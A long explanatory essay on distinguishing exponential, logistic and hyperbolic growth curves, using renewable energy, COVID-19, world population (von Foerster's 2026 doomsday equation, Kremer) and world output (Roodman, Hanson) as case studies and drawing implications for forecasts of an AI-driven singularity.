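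In the hyperbolic equation dx/dt = kx^p, the percentage growth rate is kx^(p-1), so each doubling of x multiplies it by 2^(p-1). When p is 2, the growth rate doubles every time x does, and the increase is noticeable after a few doublings. When p is 1.1, the growth rate rises by only 7% per doubling of x, which noise easily hides.

Suppose p is 1.1 and the next doubling will take four months. The last five doublings then took 5.7, 5.3, 4.9, 4.6 and 4.3 months, or about two years in total. An exponential curve fitted to those two years would stay within about 11% of the true values. But the hyperbola reaches infinity in 60 months, while an exponential that kept doubling every four months would have grown about 30,000-fold by then.

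### Acceleration towards a ceiling

Hyperbolic and logistic growth are not mutually exclusive. Multiplying the hyperbolic equation for p = 2 by the logistic brake gives

dx/dt = kx^2(1 - x/K)

The percentage growth rate is kx(1 - x/K), which rises until x reaches K/2 and then falls. The absolute gain per year, kx^2 - kx^3/K, goes on rising until its derivative, 2kx - 3kx^2/K, is zero, which happens at x = 2K/3. For more than half of the way to the ceiling, then, the curve is at least as steep every year as the year before, and for exactly half of the way it bends upwards even on a logarithmic axis. **Acceleration does not rule out a ceiling.**

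With the numbers used earlier for the separate curves (a start at 1, k = 0.1 a year and a ceiling of 100), the combined curve reaches 10 after 9.2 years and the pure hyperbola after 9. After 10 years, when the hyperbola reaches infinity, the combined curve is at about 27 and still accelerating. Its growth rate peaks three months later at 250% a year. Less than four months after that, the curve has reached 90 and growth is nearly over.

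When feedback is weaker, the growth rate starts to fall earlier, which gives more warning of the ceiling. For a general p, the growth rate peaks when x is (p - 1)/p of the ceiling. If p is 1.2, the peak comes at one sixth of the ceiling, when x still has a sixfold increase ahead of it.

### Choices that decide a fit

Many curves pass close to the same early points, so the result of a fit often depends on choices that have little to do with the data, such as how to measure error. Most fitting programs minimize the total squared error, which the forecaster can calculate from the raw values or from their logarithms. With raw values, a 10% miss at x = 1,000 counts a million times as much as a 10% miss at x = 1, so the last few points largely determine the curve. With logarithms, both misses count the same, which suits data whose errors grow in proportion to the values, as is common with growing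 quantities. A comparison between two curves is fair only if it uses the same kind of error for both.

A dispute over renewable energy shows how much this can matter. *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes, 2017) fitted exponential and logistic curves to the world's wind and solar capacity up to 2015, when the total was about 660 gigawatts. The logistic curve fitted better, with a ceiling between 1,218 and 1,633 gigawatts and an inflection point between 2015 and 2017, right at the end of the data.

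Rypdal (2017), in *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred*, repeated the exercise for solar power and then added one new data point, for 2016. The new point changed the logistic curve dramatically in the fit to raw values, but neither curve moved visibly in the fit to logarithms. Rypdal concluded that the data were not enough to decide between the two models.

Hansen and colleagues also argued that the percentage growth rate was already falling, as a logistic curve requires. But in their own table, growth in combined capacity fell from 30% in 2011 to 19% in 2013, then rose to 21% in 2015.

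A logistic curve has one more free parameter than an exponential, its ceiling. If the ceiling is enormous, the curve is practically an exponential, so the best logistic curve always fits at least as well as the best exponential. The same is true of a hyperbola whose exponent p is free to approach 1. A slightly better fit is therefore no evidence for the more complicated curve. Statisticians often correct for this by penalizing each extra parameter.

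The pattern of the errors can be more informative than their total. If a curve has the right shape, the points should scatter on both sides of it. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post, applies this check to exponential curves that the management professor Ethan Mollick had drawn through AI test scores. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark with a maximum score of 100%, the eight newest models all fell below the curve. The post takes this as evidence that AI progress itself is logistic, but the 100% limit is a feature of the test. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model series whose capability rose linearly forever would still trace a logistic curve on every benchmark.

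A stricter check is to hide the latest points, fit each curve to the rest and see which predicts the hidden points better, as Epoch AI has done for AI capabilities. A curve with extra parameters does not automatically do better on this check. But the check tests forecasts only as far ahead as the hidden period is long. In the logistic example, ceilings of 100 and 10,000 give predictions that differ by about 6% after a year, so a successful one-year forecast would be little reason to prefer either ceiling.

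When the data are uninformative, a forecast depends mostly on prior assumptions. One standard way to express ignorance about the ceiling gives it a 1 in m chance of being more than m times the current level. That means a 50% chance that the ceiling is less than twice the current level and a 1% chance that it is more than a hundred times the current level. Another forecaster might consider every order of magnitude up to a millionfold increase equally likely, which would raise the latter chance to 67%, and early data would barely change either forecaster's estimate.

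Assumptions about a singularity work the same way, even ones that may sound neutral. Suppose the next doubling will take four months. A forecaster who considers all values of p between 1 and 2 equally likely has assumed a 50% chance of a singularity within 14 months. One who considers all dates for a singularity in the next twenty years equally likely has assumed a 50% chance that p is below 1.05.

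Even a test of statistical methods can depend on the prior. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from a logistic curve before its inflection point and estimated the ceiling, whose true value was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The prior probably helped keep these averages close to 1, because it allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value. At three of the five points, the curve's height was smaller than the typical noise. With a prior that allowed ceilings up to 100, the averages would probably have been far higher.

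### How logistic forecasts have performed

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) measured how well a forecaster can estimate a ceiling when the process really is logistic. They generated artificial data from logistic curves, added random noise and ran about 35,000 fits. Their rule of thumb is that the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%.

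Half of the range means everything up to the inflection point. In the example with a ceiling of 100, the forecaster would have to wait 26.5 months, until x was 50 and could double only once more. The estimates are much worse for records that stop earlier. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fitted logistic curves to early and middle data only and found an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, reports that some forecasters trust no estimate made before the midpoint.

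Hansen and colleagues reported that logistic curves fitted to data from before 1985 would have predicted the eventual levels of European hydropower and worldwide nuclear power to within 20%. The rule also explains this apparent success, because both had already passed their inflection points by then, hydropower in the late 1960s and nuclear power in about 1982.

Logistic curves fitted before the inflection point tend to put the ceiling too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Theodore Modis, a physicist who had fitted logistic curves for 22 years, warned that every fitting program produces a curve that levels off as early and as low as the data allow. To compensate, Modis recommended making several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even with this precaution, Modis's forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates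 was 18% too low ten years later, although that was within the expected margin of error.

A forecast about the internet was even less accurate. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) declared the boom over when 68% of Americans, 45% of Europeans and 8% of everyone else were online, and expected significant growth in the rest of the world to be a couple of decades away. By the end of 2018, just over half of the world's population was online, which required rapid growth outside America and Europe.

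A forecast of COVID-19 cases failed more clearly. On 16 June 2020, when the world had recorded 8.04 million cases, Wang, Zheng and colleagues forecast a peak in late October and 14.12 million infections in all. *Prediction of Epidemic Trends in COVID-19 with Logistic Model and Machine Learning* (2020) used a logistic fit to estimate the final total and a machine-learning model to predict the path towards it. Sandberg and colleagues pointed out that by September 2021 the count was at least ten times the forecast total.

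The predicted total was only 1.8 times the number of cases already recorded. This matches the pattern Sandberg and colleagues describe, in which early fits put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They suggest treating such a ceiling as a lower bound. New waves of infection also contributed to the error, since the pandemic did not follow a single S-curve. But a forecaster in June 2020 could not have learned from the curve that more waves were coming.

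Forecasts that state their uncertainty do better, though they may not help much with planning. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into the country's lockdown. Growth in active cases was already slowing, but the model gave only a 26% chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak. Spain tightened the lockdown the next day, and the peak came around 18 April.

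The team also ran the model on artificial data without noise, and a wide range of futures remained possible. They traced the uncertainty to exponential growth, which turns tiny differences in the parameters into large differences later. A slowdown was ambiguous too, because it could lead either to a peak or to a new period of exponential growth at a lower rate.

Even recognising a turning point that has already happened takes time. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that a model of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto could detect each turning point only 5 to 10 days after it occurred. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that the estimated size of Brazil's Zika epidemic stabilised once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

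### Observations that would separate the curves

The most direct evidence is how long each successive doubling takes. The table gives these times in months for six curves that all start with a doubling time of about four months.

| Curve | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7.7 | never |
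| Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Hyperbolic, p = 1.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Hyperbolic, p = 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Combined, p = 2, ceiling 100 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.23 | never |

Two or three doublings would be enough to recognise a hyperbola with p = 2, but telling p = 1.1 from an exponential takes more. If each doubling time is uncertain by 20%, the difference does not clearly exceed the error of a single measurement until about the fifth doubling, though fitting all the doubling times together could detect it somewhat sooner. The hyperbola with p = 2 and the combined curve stay close for four doublings and differ clearly only near the ceiling.

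A steadily lengthening doubling time would suggest a logistic curve. The growth rate has fallen by 10% when x reaches a tenth of the ceiling. If the doubling time was initially four months, the inflection point follows about 13 months later, so a forecaster who could reliably detect the 10% fall would have about a year's notice. The growth rate would have to keep falling as x rose, because a single drop could just mean that growth had changed to a slower exponential.

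Even a real inflection may end only one stage of growth. Modis describes successive S-curves as new technologies replace old ones. If progress in a single AI method levelled off, that would not show a ceiling on AI ability as a whole. The slowdown would have to persist after developers switched to new methods.

Evidence from outside the curve can be available much earlier, while growth still looks exponential. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than the population contains, whatever the case counts. Sandberg and colleagues consider this kind of knowledge the main remedy for unreliable fits. For AI, limits on chips, electricity and training data bear on the ceiling, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research bear on the feedback exponent.

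## World population: a hyperbolic trend that ended

Most forecasts of a singularity give a date that is still in the future. A famous exception is the prediction by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday* (1960), that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. Their equation had fitted almost two thousand years of population estimates, and the record shows fairly clearly when and why it stopped fitting.

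### The 1960 forecast

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, and so drew logistic curves. Von Foerster and his two colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought people might be different. Flies compete with each other, but people communicate and can join forces against nature. A larger population might therefore grow faster in percentage terms. To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

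N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 - t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The power of 0.99 corresponds to a feedback exponent p of 2.01, so a population twice as large grew about twice as fast. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%.

The predicted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and describes the whole forecast as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act on population growth. Von Foerster's paper called for families of just over two children.

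The fit was serious, however. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also noted that they were extending the record by only 4%. This made the forecast sound safer than it was, because that extension had to contain infinitely many doublings, compared with four or five in the previous two thousand years.

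The table compares the formula with the actual population counts. The counts up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993). Each growth rate is the yearly average from that row's date to the next.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
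| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | | |

The formula's figure for 1960 is about 8% too low, and its figure for 2020 is more than three times the actual population. In between, its totals looked accurate for a surprisingly long time. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, the real population was still ahead of the formula. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, and by the 1980s it was well below what the formula required. Anyone who compared only the totals would have noticed the failure about thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

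### People, ideas and food

Von Foerster's team said little about how cooperation speeds up growth. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a feedback loop. A larger population has more potential inventors, and since an idea takes the same effort to discover however many people use it, technology advances faster. Better technology produces more food from the same land. As long as food limits the population, the extra food leads to more people rather than richer ones, and the larger population produces more ideas.

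In equations, let A be the level of technology and α (alpha) a number below 1. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = A · N^α

so output per person falls as people crowd onto the land. If the population always grows until income per person is back at subsistence, N is proportional to A^(1/(1-α)). With α = 2/3, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. Kremer then assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so that technology's growth rate is gN, where g is research productivity per person. Together these assumptions give

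dN/dt = gN^2/(1 - α)

which is the simplest hyperbolic equation, with p = 2.

To test it, Kremer compared population size with subsequent growth rate over 37 periods, starting in one million BCE. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra growth a year, whereas there should be no relationship if technology advanced independently of population. Three other sets of population estimates gave between 0.50 and 0.82. Growth was already accelerating before modern industry, averaging less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from then until 1600.

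The ancient figures are very rough. For 4000 BCE, Kremer's main source gives 7 million people and another gives 86.5 million. A more basic problem is that something other than population could explain the pattern. Kremer found that an exponential function of the date, with a suitable constant, could replace population in the regression. The world has only one history, so its population record alone can't show that more people caused faster progress.

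Kremer therefore looked for populations that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from each other. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have progressed faster. By 1500, their levels of technology matched their order of size. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then Australia. Tasmania lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

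If size made no difference, the four regions that still had people would have ranked in this order by chance one time in 24. That is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model predicted the ranking better than it predicted population densities. When Kremer set research productivity to match the Old World's density in 1500, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, against an estimated 0.36. Still, the comparison supports the claim that more people produce more ideas in a way that a good fit to a single curve cannot.

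### Why growth slowed

The simple model assumes that the population adjusts to new technology immediately. In Kremer's fuller version, the population can grow only at a limited rate. As technological progress speeds up, output eventually grows faster than the population, and people get richer. At first, higher incomes raise population growth because more children survive. Above a certain income, parents have fewer children because their time is worth more, women can earn more outside the home, and families spend longer educating each child. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

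More output then no longer produces more people, which breaks the loop. The acceleration itself causes this by raising incomes, without famine or any shortage of land. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. According to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026), women now have about one child fewer on average than in 1990, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

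**The world totals available in 1960 showed no sign of the coming slowdown.** Growth had risen from 0.9% a year in the 1920s to 1.1% in the 1930s, 1.3% in the 1940s and 1.8% in the 1950s. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds that growth briefly exceeded its hyperbolic trend around 1950, just before falling below it. A forecaster looking for the falling growth rate of a logistic curve would have found a rising one.

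Regional figures were more suggestive. In Kremer's data, Europe's growth fell from 0.85% a year in 1875–1900 to 0.75% in 1900–1925 and 0.37% in 1925–1950. But those years included two world wars, and growth recovered after 1950. To infer from Europe's slowdown that world growth would slow too, a forecaster would have needed a theory of why richer people have smaller families.

Even in 1993 the statistics were ambiguous. Kremer had data up to 1990 and used a Chow test, which checks whether a relationship differs before and after a chosen date. He found little evidence of a break in 1970 when he gave more weight to growth rates measured over longer periods, but he did find one without the weights. Kremer believed the slowdown was real mainly because it came from rising incomes, whereas earlier dips had come from wars and epidemics.

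The time people take to grow old enough to have children was a predictable limit on this growth from the start. By 2013 the formula required the population to double in seven years, less than half that time. A minimum generation time would limit the feedback loop in AI research in the same way. Human biology would have ended the hyperbolic trend early in this century at the latest, but smaller families ended it decades sooner.

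### Twelve thousand years of data

Yakovenko (2025) repeated the analysis in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Yakovenko plotted 1/N, where N is population, against time because hyperbolic growth would appear as a straight line. The results suggest that no single hyperbola fits the whole period.

From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. It then gradually sped up, following the equation

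dN/dt = (N/T)(1 + N/N_B)

with T = 2,800 years and N_B = 390 million people. This is the orthologistic equation, with a plus where the logistic equation has a minus. The curve has a singularity, but not until the year 3130. Around 1700 the population switched to a much faster path of the same kind, which soon became almost exactly hyperbolic and pointed to a singularity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels.

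On this reading, the predicted date of the singularity moved eleven centuries earlier within a fairly short period. With perfect census data and the right equation, Charlemagne would have predicted it for 3130. The claim that he could have come within 300 years of 2026 relied on fitting one curve to periods with different rates of acceleration.

After 2000 the points leave the straight line, and 1/N stops falling so fast. Yakovenko describes the bend with

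1/N = √((2030 - t)^2 + 32^2)/C

where C is 263 billion. Long before 2030, the 32 hardly matters and the equation is an ordinary hyperbola. Close to 2030, it keeps 1/N above zero, so the infinity becomes a peak of 8.23 billion people. The population then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062.

The data clearly show the hyperbola from 1700 to 2000 and the later slowdown, but the peak in 2030 is mostly a product of the chosen equation, whose symmetrical curve has to turn down at the date of the old singularity. The forecast also already looks too low. Yakovenko's last data point is 8.06 billion for mid-2023, and at the recent pace of roughly 70 million more people a year, the population would have passed 8.23 billion by the end of 2025.

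Nielsen used the same kind of plot on other data and found different breaks. In that analysis, growth followed three separate hyperbolas, and the Industrial Revolution made no difference to it. Nielsen's parameters imply a singularity date for each:

| Period | Implied singularity | Time left when the trend ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 to 500 BCE | about 100 CE | 600 years |
| 500 to 1200 CE | 2013 | 800 years |
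| 1400 to 1950 CE | 2037 | 90 years |

The earliest of these breaks rests on very uncertain estimates, and researchers disagree about whether anything changed around 1700, so the number of breaks is unsettled. Kremer tested for a break in 1800 and found one only when he left out the data after 1960. But Nielsen and Yakovenko both find that population left more than one path towards a singularity, sometimes for a slower path and sometimes for a faster one.

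### What the population record implies for AI

World population supports the view that trends heading toward a singularity end before they reach it. The growth rate stopped rising about sixty years before von Foerster's doomsday, when the population was only a few billion. The date was still informative as a deadline, because the trend had to change before then. The hyperbola described past population better than a simple exponential, but its forecast was much worse. A forecaster who assumed in 1960 that growth would stay at the 1950s rate of 1.8% would have predicted 9 billion people for 2020, about 15% too many.

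People who expect an AI singularity can also draw on this case. The loop broke at the link from output to people, while ideas went on raising output. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that slower population growth cancelled the singularity, and that AI could bring it back by turning money into researchers. The restored loop would also avoid the delay of raising children, since copying an AI system takes far less time.

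However, restoring the link would not necessarily restore hyperbolic growth. In the old loop, a 1% improvement in technology supported about 3% more people, whereas a 1% gain in AI efficiency provides only 1% more AI labour on the same computers. If we put Kremer's food link into Jones's idea equation, population growth is hyperbolic whenever the returns to research, λ/β, exceed 1 - α, or one third in the example. An AI loop that relies on efficiency alone needs returns above 1. Returns between one third and 1 could therefore have produced the past hyperbolic growth but would be too low for an AI singularity, unless growing output also buys more computers.

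Kremer combined the steepness of the historical acceleration with modern growth rates to estimate λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which implies returns of 2. That would be more than enough, but the estimate is weak. It puts λ above the maximum of 1 in Jones's theory, and it treats the whole population as potential researchers. The number of professional researchers has grown much faster than the population, so returns measured per researcher would be lower.

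A new feedback loop could also break for reasons that its equation leaves out. Parents in rich countries could afford more children than their grandparents could, but chose to have fewer. Companies and governments could likewise decide to spend a smaller share of a growing economy on AI research, and we could not predict that decision from past AI progress.

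## World output over twelve thousand years

The population loop broke because richer parents had fewer children, but output kept growing, and a richer world can still pay for more research. Forecasters who think the old acceleration could return therefore look at gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas early doublings took thousands of years. David Roodman of the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) made the most thorough attempt to describe this history with one accelerating curve. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he fitted a model to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and got a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite.

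### The data

GWP is population times average income, here in 1990 dollars. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplied 4 million people by $400 a year, which the economic historian Angus Maddison considered a bare subsistence income, and got $1.6 billion. The figure for 2019 is $73.6 trillion, or 46,000 times as much.

Maddison estimated incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for many dates since. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. The assumption is probably wrong for at least the Black Death. Average income in the series falls slightly afterward, but historians think that Europeans became richer.

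Estimated income per person rose only from $400 to $453 between 10,000 BCE and 1000 CE, so the GWP series for that period closely tracks population. The population figures up to 1400 come from the same atlas that Kremer used. Roodman's model therefore doesn't independently test whether ancient population grew hyperbolically. Its new evidence comes mainly from the last two centuries, when incomes rose sharply and output no longer followed population.

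### Growth with random shocks

Roodman's equation is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

where Y is GWP. The first term is the hyperbolic equation with a feedback exponent p of 1 + B. It represents the part of output that people reinvest. The second term allows for slow decay, since skills fade and people sometimes lose ideas. In the last term, dW is a random shock at every instant, as likely to be good as bad, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

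Shocks have lasting effects because the growth rate depends on the current level of output. If B is 0.55, a plague that cuts output by a third also cuts the growth rate by a fifth, which delays later growth. An early invention has the opposite effect. In one simulated history output exploded before 3000 BCE, while in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE.

The square root makes the equation solvable. The quantity X = Y^(-B) then follows a random process that economists already use in finance and that has exact formulas for its probabilities. X corresponds to 1/x in the straight-line check for a hyperbola. It drifts down towards zero, and output becomes infinite when X reaches zero. The formulas give a probability distribution for each GWP figure based on the one before it, however many years separate them. Roodman chose the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the actual sequence of figures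 most probable, and gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are more uncertain.

The estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. The median date of 2047 has a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. In the fitted model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make a singularity possible rather than inevitable.

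### Fit and misses

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account, compares actual output with 10,000 simulated histories that all start in 10,000 BCE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This is weak support for the model, because Roodman had fitted it to the same figures, and because output at one date depends so much on output at the previous date that a path near the middle tends to stay there.

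A stricter check finds each figure's percentile in the distribution that the model predicts from the previous figure alone. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no pattern from one date to the next. They were spread evenly enough, but high percentiles tended to follow high ones and low percentiles to follow low ones. A pattern this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

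The pattern is clearest when the model predicts each figure from earlier data only. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All the figures since 1990 have been low relative to the predictions. Roodman's model thus predicted a slower Industrial Revolution and much faster growth in recent decades than occurred. The table shows the growth rate that the fitted equation gives, without its shocks, for output at the start of each period.

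| Period | GWP at start | Yearly growth, equation | Yearly growth, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–1000 | $78 billion | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | $120 billion | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| 1700–1820 | $397 billion | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1870–1913 | $1.1 trillion | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | $5.3 trillion | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1970–1980 | $13.8 trillion | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 1990–2000 | $27.1 trillion | 4.2% | 3.1% |
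| 2010–2019 | $53.7 trillion | 6.2% | 3.6% |

Actual growth peaked at 5% a year in the 1960s. By 2019 the equation required more than 7%, about twice the actual rate.

Recent growth has also been much smoother than the model assumes. The equation ties the size of the shocks to the size of the economy, and by 2019 a typical one-year shock is about 10% of output. In Roodman's data, output never fell by more than 1% or rose by more than 8% in any year after 1950. Assuming such large shocks makes the model hard to refute, because even a decade of growth at half the expected rate counts as only moderately bad luck.

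The predicted singularity has moved later as new data have come in. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later. A different GWP series by the economist Brad De Long, also ending in 2000, gave 2022, which has already passed. Even with the parameters held fixed, growth at 3.5% a year from 2019 would move the date later by about half a year every year.

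The projected date of the singularity depends more on choices about modern data than on errors in the ancient figures. When Roodman divided the oldest figures by 2.7, with smaller corrections for later ones, the date moved to 2050. Multiplying instead moved it to 2043. Using a figure for every year after 1950, rather than one per decade, moved it to 2073.

### Reinvestment and collapse

Economic theory gives some reason to expect output to accelerate when part of it is invested in technology as well as in workers, skills and capital. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit of each of these four inputs and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling workers, skills and capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from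 2 units to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by 9, to 36.

Robert Solow's model, which economists have used since the 1950s, avoids the acceleration by assuming that technology and the number of workers grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Steady growth is therefore built into such models.

An economy that reinvests in all its inputs can explode even if ideas get harder to find. In Roodman's multi-input model, a given investment produces new technology in proportion to A^φ, where A is the level of technology. American data for 1930–2015 suggest a φ of about -3, so when A doubles, each dollar of investment produces about an eighth as much new technology. With Roodman's other parameters, the economy still explodes for any φ above -9.

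That result depends on output creating more people and skills. If population and skills grow independently of output, the same condition requires φ to be above about -0.43, so -3 is far too low. This may explain why growth stopped accelerating after the demographic transition. It also fits Alexander's argument that AI could restart the acceleration. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* reports that growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour well enough.

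Reinvestment can also end in collapse. In another simulation, Roodman added natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up. At first the resources accumulate, which brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. But as output soars, production uses them up much faster than they can recover, and output falls to zero. Roodman picked the rates for illustration, and nobody in the simulation conserves resources or finds substitutes when they run short, so it is not a forecast. It shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without output ever reaching infinity.

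Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047 or any other year. The model leaves out the time innovations take to spread, how people change their behaviour as conditions change, and the limited supply of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior. He takes the singularity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, but he thinks output could also plunge.

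### Hanson's growth modes

The runs of high and low percentiles suggest that growth may have changed in jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described economic history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last. He extended De Long's GWP series back to two million BCE and fitted two models to it. One adds several exponentials together, so that each new "growth mode" starts small and eventually outgrows the old one. The other, which Hanson prefers, has an extra parameter for each transition that sets how sudden it is.

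| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Intermediate | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The intermediate mode has no obvious meaning. The simple sum seems to need it only because the Industrial Revolution was too gradual for a direct switch from farming to industry. In the preferred model, the switch is instead so slow that the industrial mode does not become the larger part of the economy until 2020. Hanson, in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, likewise wrote that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of six years, but so far it has not come close. Under this model, growth at the halfway point in 2020 should have been the average of the farming and industrial rates, about 5.5% a year, but it was only 3.6% in the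 2010s.

By Hanson's measure, the simple sum has an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the sum needs eight parameters, while the hyperbola needs at most three. The data are also far too inaccurate for the difference to mean much. One historical database puts the uncertainty in world population at 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700.

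A better argument for the modes is a test in which Hanson used only data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred model did worse, predicting 22-fold growth.

Hanson also used the modes to predict another jump. In the preferred model, each transition made the economy double roughly 140 to 250 times as fast, if the growth of animal brains counts as the mode before foraging. A similar speed-up from industry would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The timing is much less certain. One way of extrapolating gives 2067 or 2075, but another gives 1976 or 1996. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects that some time in the next century or so, the economy will take about five years or less to switch to doubling every month or faster.

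### The dispute over ancient growth

Hanson's modes and Roodman's hyperbola differ most clearly in the farming era. Growth should have had roughly the same average rate from the beginnings of farming until shortly before the Industrial Revolution if farming was a single mode, but should have sped up throughout if growth was hyperbolic. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the data are too poor to show which is right.

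As far as Ben Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older atlas. Roodman's series uses the same atlas, so it has the same problem. Archaeologists can also estimate past population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. Garfinkel considers these estimates better grounded and finds them slightly at odds with a hyperbola, but he thinks there is about a one in three chance that they are useless for this question.

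Garfinkel thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. Farming societies got their energy from plants and muscles, hardly anyone went to school, and organised research played almost no part in growth. All of this changed within a few centuries. Some of the early speed-up may also have been luck, because potatoes and maize from the Americas allowed the population of the Old World to grow.

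Roodman's checks do not settle the matter. Raising or lowering all the ancient figures together hardly changes how growth in one ancient period compares with growth in the next. His statistical test rejects a constant growth rate over the whole 12,000 years, but Garfinkel rejects that too. Taken at face value, Roodman's own series does not show steady acceleration either. Output grew 0.07% a year from 5000 BCE to the year 1, and only 0.04% a year in the following millennium.

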